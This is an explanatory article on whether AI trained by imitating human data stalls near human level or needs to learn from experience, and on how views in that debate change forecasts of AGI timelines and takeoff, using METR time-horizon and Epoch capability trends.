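# How learning from human data or from experience changes forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

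## What is the dispute about learning from human data and learning from experience?

Most general-purpose AI systems today are large language models, which are neural networks that take in and produce text. They learn partly by imitating a huge amount of human writing, and partly from experience, by making attempts and receiving a signal about which ones worked. AI researchers disagree about how capable imitation can make these systems. Some think a system that learns by copying humans will stall near their level, and that going further requires learning from experience on a much larger scale. Others reply that current methods already combine the two and will keep improving. The dispute affects forecasts of when AI will match skilled people and how fast it will improve after that.

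### How developers make a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a vast body of text, most of it written by people, and run it through the network piece by piece. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. Developers measure the computation this takes in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

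Pretraining is the main case of imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce what humans wrote or did. The pretraining loss formula contains no term for truth or usefulness, so if a passage contains an algebra mistake, the best possible prediction of that passage includes the mistake.

A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but is unreliable at answering questions or carrying out instructions, so developers train it further. Some of this training is more imitation, using sample answers by experts. The rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The model produces a complete answer without being given the correct next word, the answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. RL therefore increases the expected reward over the model's own output.

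People can supply the score by choosing the answer they like best from several. Asking a person every time would be slow, so developers commonly train a second network to predict those choices. A program can also supply the score, which is then called a verifiable reward. For example, a computer can run tests on code the model wrote, or a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof the model wrote.

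Experience-driven learning is training on data the system produces by acting and observing the results. RL with verifiable rewards clearly qualifies. RL from human ratings is a borderline case, because the model produces the answers but people rate them. Both kinds of training usually end when the model is deployed, and its weights then stay fixed. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, is a separate goal.

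### Timelines and takeoff

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled humans. Forecasters define AGI differently, so two people who name the same year may be predicting different things. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff is a short one. A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend. Researchers often measure this trend by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take skilled humans and still be one the model completes at a stated success rate.

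Catch-up is progress towards what human experts can already do, and frontier expansion is progress beyond what any human can do or knows. Both sides agree that imitation is good for catch-up, so the dispute is mainly about frontier expansion.

### Silver and Sutton's thesis

The best-known argument for learning from experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a short essay from April 2025 by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that imitation has produced systems of remarkable breadth, but they deny that imitation alone can produce superhuman ability across many important fields.

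They first argue that in mathematics, coding and science, most of the sources good enough to improve an already strong system have been used in training or soon will be, and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures for either claim. They add that a new theorem or technology is by definition absent from the existing record, so a system can't find it by copying that record.

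The essay also argues that human scoring puts an "impenetrable" ceiling on a system's performance. When a human expert scores an answer by looking at it, the score reflects what the expert expects to work. A better strategy that the expert fails to appreciate gets a low mark, and training steers the system away from it. Silver and Sutton propose using a grounded reward instead, which is a signal that comes from the consequences of the action, such as exam results for a tutoring system, resting heart rate for a health assistant, or measured strength for a new material. People can still provide this signal. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it supplies a prejudgement. "Impenetrable" seems too strong, since people can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found themselves,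 and raters can therefore pull a system some way above their own performance. But the limit still applies where quality can be judged only from the outcome.

A fixed stock of text is worth less to a system the more the system already knows, and Silver and Sutton expect the same of any fixed recipe for generating artificial data. Learning from experience, by contrast, can produce better data as the system improves. A program that learns Go by playing itself, for example, faces a stronger opponent each time it gets better. Silver and Sutton also argue that a system that had learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each of these stages by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that a machine has to do the same.

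Silver and Sutton hold a much milder view than the one people often attribute to them. They acknowledge that earlier RL systems, which belong to their own tradition, mastered board games and video games, where a simulator supplies unlimited practice and an exact score, but never extended to open-ended problems in the real world. Human data provided the generality that those systems lacked. Silver and Sutton want to recover self-discovery without giving up that generality, and they say that today's technology is already a sufficient foundation for doing so. They also note that experience and human data "are not exact opposites".

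### What AlphaProof learned from

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton say AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard.

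The technical paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), came out seven months after the essay. It gives a fuller account and counts different things. The team first pretrained a network in the ordinary way, on next-token prediction over about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it to imitate about 300,000 single proof steps from a human-written library. In the long RL phase that followed, the system tried to prove or disprove statements and got feedback from Lean on whether it had succeeded.

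The team needed a supply of formal statements because mathematics has no fixed starting position like the empty board in Go. Human mathematicians had formalised far too few problems, so the team used a language model to translate roughly 1 million natural-language problems into about 80 million formal ones. Bad translations did little harm, since one can usually still try to prove or refute a garbled statement.

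Both sides can cite AlphaProof, which learned from human data and from experience but got most of its proof practice from experience. Hubert and colleagues report that its success rate on unseen problems rose steadily during reinforcement learning, starting from the level it had reached through imitation, which is what Silver and Sutton would predict. But they also call pretraining "an essential foundation" for what followed, and the problems originally came from humans.

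In 2024, it was also a case of catch-up. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry and needed days of computation. Together with a second program that handled geometry, it reached a silver-medal score, which the best teenagers exceed. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two later Lean-based provers each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates, and one of them, AxiomProver, has settled open research conjectures. Settling those conjectures is frontier expansion on a small scale, in the field where answers are easiest to check.

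### The case for building on human text

The opposing view is that trial and error needs some early successes to learn from. A system that starts from nothing and attempts a hard problem fails every time, so its score never changes and it learns nothing. If it succeeds one time in fifty, RL can reinforce what worked. Pretraining on human text supplies those early successes across a very wide range of subjects. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued roughly that imitation gives the model a reasonable first approach to most problems, which experience can then improve. Patel added that people who hold this view also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but they expect a language model to do the learning.

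They can point to language models further trained with RL, which have reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and to coding models, which improve by running their own programs and seeing what breaks. They also draw an analogy with human learning. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no Arctic hunter could work out from first principles how to catch a seal and prepare it safely. Instead, each generation copies its elders and then makes small improvements. If human culture advanced by imitating first and experimenting second, the same order may work for machines.

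Sutton rejects nearly all of this. He told Patel that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that prior knowledge is only knowledge if there is some fact to test it against. In his view, next-word prediction gives the model no goal and hence no right answer. This objection is fair for pretraining but much weaker once developers add RL with a verifiable reward. When Patel raised this point, Sutton conceded that in mathematics the models do in some way have the goal of finding a proof. But he called mathematics a special case, closer to calculation, and said that "the empirical world has to be learned."

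Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that AI methods that exploit growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He expects language models to lose in the same way, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and neglect whatever scales better. He admitted to Patel that this claim about researchers' psychology is speculation. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning don't conflict in principle and "should be friends". So his objection to starting from human text is mainly about how research communities behave, and researchers who have seen RL succeed have less reason to neglect it.

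### Why the question is now one of degree

The frontier models of 2026 are pretrained on human text and then trained with RL, much of it with verifiable rewards, and nobody is proposing to stop at imitation. Two questions remain open. The first is how far RL scales, meaning whether more computation keeps improving ability at a tolerable cost. The second is how far it generalises, meaning whether skill gained on tasks where a program can check the answer carries over to fields where no program can.

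Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually. They are pessimistic about generalisation because they think people still do too much of the work. In the Sequoia Capital conversation they call reliance on synthetic data a big mistake. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, offered self-driving cars as a counterexample, since several newer companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust to real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator, find where it differed from the road and fix it. The same objection can be made to RL for language models, where people write many of the tasks and the programs that check them. This training is experience-driven by the definition above, but how widely it applies depends on how many kinds of work people can turn into a task with a score. Javed's objection weakens if AI systems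 can take over building the tasks.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about a "wall" for language models usually combine several propositions, and a person can accept one without the others.

One claim is that human data is running out. This is about supply, and could be true even if there were no limit to what AI could learn by imitating people. Sutton argues that the internet is finite and that the world is vastly bigger than anything people have stored online. Someone who agrees may still expect no slowdown, because experience can take over as the source of new data. That was the hopeful message of the 2025 essay.

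Another hypothesis, the human-data cap, is that models trained on human data cannot go far beyond the best humans, even with an endless supply of text. The weaker form covers only imitation "in isolation", as Silver and Sutton word it, so it implies little about hybrids. A stronger form holds that RL on top of a language model only sharpens abilities already learned from human data, so the cap applies to hybrids too. Even the stronger form allows for a single system that matches the best human in every field, which would surpass any living person in breadth and meet most definitions of AGI.

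The most radical claim is that language models are a dead end and that superhuman AI needs a new paradigm, with a training method as different from today's language models as those were from what came before. In Patel's summary, Sutton holds this view mainly because language models cannot learn on the job. Silver has moved in the same direction since the essay. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they are based on human knowledge, while some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI think such models can achieve a great deal. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had reached a valuation of $5 billion by September 2026 and intends to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.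 Investors evidently take this approach seriously, but their investment is not evidence that the alternatives will fail.

AlphaProof shows why the first of these claims does not imply the last. Few human proofs were available in Lean, and imitating them left the system far short of its final performance. But the network that went on to generate its own proofs was first trained on next-token prediction, like any language model. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) likewise lists the scaling of models and data separately from paradigm shifts among the routes from AGI to superintelligence. A shortage of text or a ceiling on pure imitation would make progress depend more on RL, which developers already have. Forecasters need to add time for inventing a replacement only if language models are a dead end.

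## How does a view on the dispute turn into a forecast?

A forecaster who is unsure whether language models are a dead end can estimate a timeline and a takeoff speed for each possible answer, then combine the estimates, weighting each by how likely that answer seems.

Three cases cover the main positions. In case A, current hybrid methods reach AGI, using larger models and more of today's mix of pretraining and RL. In case B, imitation reaches a limit, but known methods of learning from experience go further once developers scale them up. In case C, AGI requires a new paradigm. Cases A and B are hard to separate because they use the same ingredients, but in case B progress flattens out unless experience supplies most of the training, which takes many more practice tasks and much more computation for RL.

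### What each case implies

Case A gives the earliest dates, and nothing about the method causes a stall near human level. Forecasters in this case can extrapolate existing trends, but not to a precise year. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists 14 mistakes that Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, often sees in AGI forecasts. One is extrapolating a trend that has no clear finish line. The time horizon of AI models may keep growing exactly as it has, for example, but people have proposed first a working day and then a working week as the length that matters, and nobody has shown that either corresponds to AGI. Another mistake is believing that the current benchmark is the last one. Ord used to think that AI was about one benchmark away from the goal, and now thinks there could be ten more.

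Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a detailed model of takeoff speed in case A. He assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. According to a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He estimates that this would take about three years, with AI far beyond human level within roughly another year. The main reason for this speed is that training a model takes much more computation than running it. In one of Davidson's sample calculations, a tenth of the computing power that trained the first AGI could run 100 million copies of it, all working on better AI software. Waiting for long training runs and new chip factories would slow them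 down.

The three-year figure is very uncertain. It depends on how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs than the first, and Davidson's range for that runs from 10 times to a billion times, with the most weight around 10,000 times. But the model shows that a takeoff can be gradual, with no jumps, and still be over in a few years.

In case B, the date and the stall both depend on the field. AI keeps improving at mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers, but in other fields it may stay near human level for some time. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gives the example of running a café. The real world does eventually provide a score, but a system that learned the way today's models learn mathematics would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that skill at well-specified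 tasks might carry over to messy ones, or that companies could pay people to grade long pieces of work, which by some estimates would only double the cost of a training run. Ord agreed that both were possible.

AGI, as defined here, covers nearly all cognitive work, so in case B the slowest important fields determine its date. AI could be far better than humans at mathematics years earlier. The speed also varies by field, because a system can practise proofs as fast as its computers allow but has to wait for a café's accounts to come in. Ord's list includes the mistake of assuming that capabilities arrive together, which distorts forecasts most in case B.

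In case C, developers have to find a new method and then scale it up, so dates are later on average. A stall is also most likely in this case, although "near human level" may be a poor description of the stalled systems. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a forum post, predicts that language models will fall short of AGI. It describes a possible outcome in which they can do half of all familiar tasks that would take a person a thousand years, but fail at simple arithmetic and never have a new idea. Such a system would change the world a great deal without meeting the definition of AGI.

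The speed of progress after a stall is harder to predict in case C than in the other two. Davidson's model is of little help here because it relies on a link between computation and ability that a much better method would break. According to the review, his report mostly assumes that no such method will appear. A new method could lead to a very fast takeoff if it arrives when the chips, money and researchers are already in place, or it could start out inefficient and take years to improve.

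### Combining the cases

The chance of AGI by a given date is a weighted average over the three cases:

P(AGI by date t) = Σ (weight of case) × P(AGI by date t, given that case)

The weights are the forecaster's probabilities for A, B and C, and must add up to 1. The formula is a standard rule of probability and holds as long as the cases cover every possibility without overlapping. Case C includes futures in which nobody ever finds the new method, which lowers the probability within that case.

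The table gives a worked example for the end of 2030. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any forecaster. The last two columns show what happens when someone becomes more pessimistic about current methods and moves 0.20 of weight from A to C.

| Case | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2030 in this case | Weight × chance | New weight | New weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current methods reach AGI | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
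| B: known methods, far more experience | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| C: new paradigm required | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Losing half one's confidence in current methods is a big change of mind, and it lowers this forecast by nine percentage points, from 0.40 to 0.31. Case B contributes the same amount before and after, so the change is the weight moved times the gap between the two chances, or 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.09.

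The gap affects the forecast as much as the weights do. Someone who expects researchers to find a new paradigm quickly might put the chance in case C at 0.45 instead of 0.15, in which case the same loss of confidence would lower the forecast by only 0.03. The gap also depends on the date. AGI by the end of next year is unlikely in all three cases, and AGI by 2100 may be likely in all three, so the dispute matters most for dates in between. Two people can therefore disagree strongly about language models and still make similar forecasts for a particular year.

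Several of the mistakes Ord identifies are errors in the inputs to this sum. One is using the same words for different forecasts. If the chance in case A refers to AI that can do most office work and the chance in case C refers to AI that could overpower humanity, their average is meaningless. Another is forecasting when AI *could* arrive instead of when it *will*. Ord thinks deliberate restraint, such as a treaty, is enough to give at least a 10% chance of no AGI by 2040. A forecast of when AGI will exist has to include the possibility of restraint in every case, and a delay caused by a treaty would not be evidence that imitation had hit a limit. Wiblin preferred to ask when AGI will be technically feasible, because that is the deadline for deciding whether to build it. Either question works if the forecaster asks the same one in all three cases.

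Ord warns against dismissing dissenting experts. He argues that when one expert disagrees with another, the other has the better picture about half the time, and each has usually missed some of what the other's field knows. This makes it hard to justify giving any of the three cases a weight near zero while well-informed researchers still defend it, though it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

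### Why the same belief can delay AGI and speed up what follows

The same formula can be used to forecast takeoff speed. Suppose the chance that AI goes from AGI to far beyond human level within a year is 0.30 in case A, 0.25 in case B and 0.50 in case C. These numbers are also illustrative, and are conditional on AGI arriving eventually. With the original weights, the chance of such a fast takeoff is 0.33. After the forecaster moves 0.20 of weight from A to C, it is 0.37. The same shift therefore lowers the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 and raises their probability of a fast takeoff.

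The direction of the change in takeoff speed depends on the assumption that takeoff is faster in case C than in case A. The main reason to think so is that chips and money keep accumulating while researchers look for the method, so they can use it at large scale as soon as they find it. Someone who expects a new method to start small and improve slowly would put the chance of a fast takeoff lower in case C than in case A, and then the same shift would lengthen both the timeline and the takeoff.

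There is also a more general connection between late arrival and fast takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, early AI tools speed up research a little and better tools speed it up more, so each level of ability arrives sooner than it otherwise would. In a sudden takeoff, AI contributes little until someone has the key insight. Astral Codex Ten points out that on a graph of both, the gradual curve is higher at every point. The usual names are therefore confusing, because powerful AI arrives earlier in the "slow" takeoff. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) opens with a similar remark by the economist Rudiger Dornbusch, that things take longer than people expect and then happen faster than they thought possible.

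A single median date leaves out how long the takeoff lasts and gives little information even about the arrival date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by Ord, gives the example of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probability curve at the time peaked in 2028 and had its median in 2030. It gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028 and a 10% chance of a date beyond 2050. Ord thinks nearly everyone would hear a median of four years as "between three and five years", which is a far narrower range than Kokotajlo's forecast.

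### What a two-humped forecast looks like

Someone who thinks that either current methods succeed soon or the field has to wait for a new idea may have a forecast with two peaks. For example, they might give equal weight to two bell curves centred on 2030 and 2042, each with a standard deviation of three years (about two-thirds of its probability lies within three years of the centre). The median of the combined distribution is 2036, but anyone who planned for that date would be planning for one the forecaster considers unlikely. It is the lowest point between the two peaks, and AGI has only about a 4% chance of arriving within a year of it, compared with 13% for the same window around 2030.

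Averaging two cases can produce a forecast with only one peak. When two bell curves have equal weight and equal width, their average has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In this example, a standard deviation of six years or more leaves one broad peak, and real uncertainty is usually at least that wide. The experts' curves that Ord reproduces in *Broad Timelines* mostly have a single peak and a long tail of late dates, as mixtures of wide, overlapping cases also tend to have.

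A real valley is more plausible if the chance of success per year drops, and Ord gives a reason to expect a drop around 2030. Much of the recent growth in training computation came from companies spending more money and chip manufacturers switching production to AI. Neither can continue for long at the same rate, because a manufacturer can move at most 100% of its production to AI chips and building new factories takes years. Ord suggests that if scaling has not delivered extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, something more than scaling may be necessary. Even so, Wiblin found it hard to believe that AGI would take until 2040, since by then the field would have at least 10,000 times as much computation and many more researchers. Even with slower growth, that would be enough computation for many experiments, so the valley may be shallow.

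The likely speed of takeoff can also depend on when AGI arrives. In the worked example, case C starts with a weight of 0.25 but makes up 35% of the outcomes in which AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. If takeoff is faster in case C than in the other cases, a fast takeoff becomes more likely the later AGI arrives.

### "Not this method" and "not soon"

The common argument that AGI is far away because language models can't reach it also depends on the premise that a replacement will take a long time. In the worked example, someone certain of case C would still put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 15%, and that number could be higher or lower depending on how quickly they expect researchers to find and scale up a new method.

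Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that it should be much higher. In the past, new paradigms have taken over when old ones stopped improving efficiently with scale. AI companies already have proposals for new methods, and the only reason they haven't pursued them is that language models still improve with scale. If that stopped, according to the post, there would be a few months of confusion while the companies tried the alternatives, and then progress would pick up where it had left off. On this view, extrapolating from language models may give roughly the right date even if a different method gets there.

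"A few months" is optimistic because it assumes that one of the existing proposals works. Ord thinks that AGI may need research breakthroughs, and that people are wrong to assume AI research is just hill-climbing (making small changes to a known design and keeping whatever helps). If the missing piece is a new idea on the scale of neural networks, having many proposals to test might not help. But the post is right that showing language models have a limit doesn't show how long it will take to replace them.

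A related error is to treat a stall as permanent. A forecast needs a probability distribution over how long the stall will last. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes the slowest scenario its author can make a good argument for, leaving aside catastrophes and deliberate pauses. In that scenario, simple scaling of data and model size sputters out, but progress doesn't stop completely.

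Forecasters can also easily mistake continued progress for a stall. A commenter on *A Bear Case*, a sceptical set of predictions from 2025, argued that language models had reached most of their general reasoning ability with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that later improvements had been superficial. But in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Several mathematicians had worked on the problem, and the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Ord was impressed, although he noted that AI systems haven't yet shown they can choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics. The result is very hard to reconcile with a plateau that began at GPT-3.5, though it doesn't settle whether current methods can reach AGI.

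## Do current forecasts already assume an answer?

Most numerical forecasts of AGI extend a trend in test scores to some threshold. The trend shows how capable each new model was, but not how its developers achieved this. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue or be replaced by something that works as well, often without considering the dispute over imitating humans and learning from experience.

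### From test scores to a date

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

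METR then plots log h against each model's release date. A straight line on that plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and a forecaster can work out when it will reach a chosen target:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and two years if it doubles every seven. The calculation does not include whether models learn from human data or from experience.

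The other main trend is in the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Epoch has estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before a speed-up in 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. By Naam's conversion, 15 points a year is roughly three doublings, or one every four months, which matches METR's recent trend. But his conversion is based on models that METR had tested, so the match does not independently confirm that trend.

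### The latest readings

METR first reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It later corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent values. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, uses a slightly slower rate, with median estimates for the doubling time of 4 and 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

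METR then ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest model reliably. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It had human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, so the upper end of the scale relied partly on guesses about how long tasks take people.

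*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new test suite that METR published on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker on work that needs judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

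The ECI has also risen quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, up from the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra in September. Five points in about two months is twice the usual rate, although they caution that this is one data point. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra had matched the score of 174 by 19 November.

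### What the trends leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the result. RL with verifiable rewards works best on tasks like these. In case B, the horizon could therefore keep rising on schedule while slower progress in other fields delayed AGI.

Some evidence suggests that the trend is broader than that. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and much of the data was less robust. The ECI's single score can also hide uneven progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software, three points behind Claude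 Fable 5.1.

Horizons are much shorter when measured from records of real work. Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of the research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person about 16 minutes. The horizon estimated from ECI scores and METR's trend is 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR timed contractors who were new to each project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

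A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its shape. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at the recent rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. Progress looks better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Their success rate rose even though the tasks were twice as long, so their horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

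### Why progress sped up in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering. By the end of that year, both trends had become steeper. Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from this.

One conclusion is that trends continue despite changes of method. The best evidence comes from figures OpenAI released on how well its models predict held-out text after pretraining alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over most of that period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from a few minutes to over two hours. Nearly all the improvement must have come from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer. Someone who predicted in 2023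 that pretraining was about to stall would have been right about OpenAI, but wrong to expect AI progress to stall too.

OpenAI produced these figures by testing its models on only a small amount of text, and it may not have corrected for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord suspects the flat stretch is an artefact of the measurement.

The other conclusion is that RL gave a one-off boost. Developers were spending so little on it in 2024 that they could multiply that amount many times without adding much to their total costs. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, which could not happen twice. Once RL is a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget and the supply of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown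 about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the boost was temporary, progress should slow towards its old rate once RL reaches this limit, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

Part of the 2024 speed-up may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement, while the same tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so the growth in their horizons overstated their improvement. But horizons kept growing at roughly the same fast rate afterwards.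 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, four doublings more, about 14 months later.

By November 2026 there was still no sign of the slowdown that the one-off explanation predicts. That counts against the explanation, but any of three other changes could have kept the trend fast even if the first easy gains from RL were over. OpenAI's pretraining score began improving again with GPT-5.3, so RL was no longer the only source of progress. Spending had risen, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. AI systems were also helping to build their successors.

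### Does a plateau fit the data as well?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data supports a coming plateau about as well as it supports continued exponential growth. The paper uses METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (released November 2025).

They first fitted a single S-curve, which grows exponentially at the start, is steepest at an inflection point and then levels off. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. They then built a model with two parts:

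horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part covers pretraining and other training that doesn't teach reasoning. The reasoning part is zero for models that weren't trained to reason. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data. The inflection point was November 2024 for the base part and June 2026 for the reasoning part.

Because the parts are multiplied together, a new technology can raise the total just as an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a declining rate, until the last curve passes its inflection point, and then flattens. So a series of methods that each ran into a limit would produce a smooth trend, and we can't tell from that trend whether another method will follow. This is the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend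 on the fitted dates.

The evidence for those dates is weak. The table gives the average squared error of each curve, with lower numbers meaning a closer fit.

| Curve | Error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. They measured every curve against the data they had used to fit it, and the two-part model has more adjustable constants than METR's. METR also fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while these errors are measured on the horizon itself. An error of ten minutes therefore counts the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a ten-second horizon, so a few recent models decide the result.

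METR objects to fitting S-curves in general because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

Models released since then have far exceeded both projections. An S-curve like the one Ge and colleagues fitted reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours on METR's original task set, so the single curve implies a ceiling of about four hours. METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as the paper. METR had changed its tasks by then, but its new estimates were mostly within the margins of error of the old ones, and the change is too small to explain a threefold difference.

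Under the two-part model, time horizons would stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flatten. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and doubling every seven months gives about seven hours by July 2026, but Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours by May. The model allows about one more doubling after its last inflection point, so its ceiling would be around 14 hours. Progress therefore exceeded both METR's original seven-month trend and the model's plateau. The later ECI records also show no levelling off, and OpenAI's renewed gains in pretraining contradict the idea that the base part had nearly finished growing.

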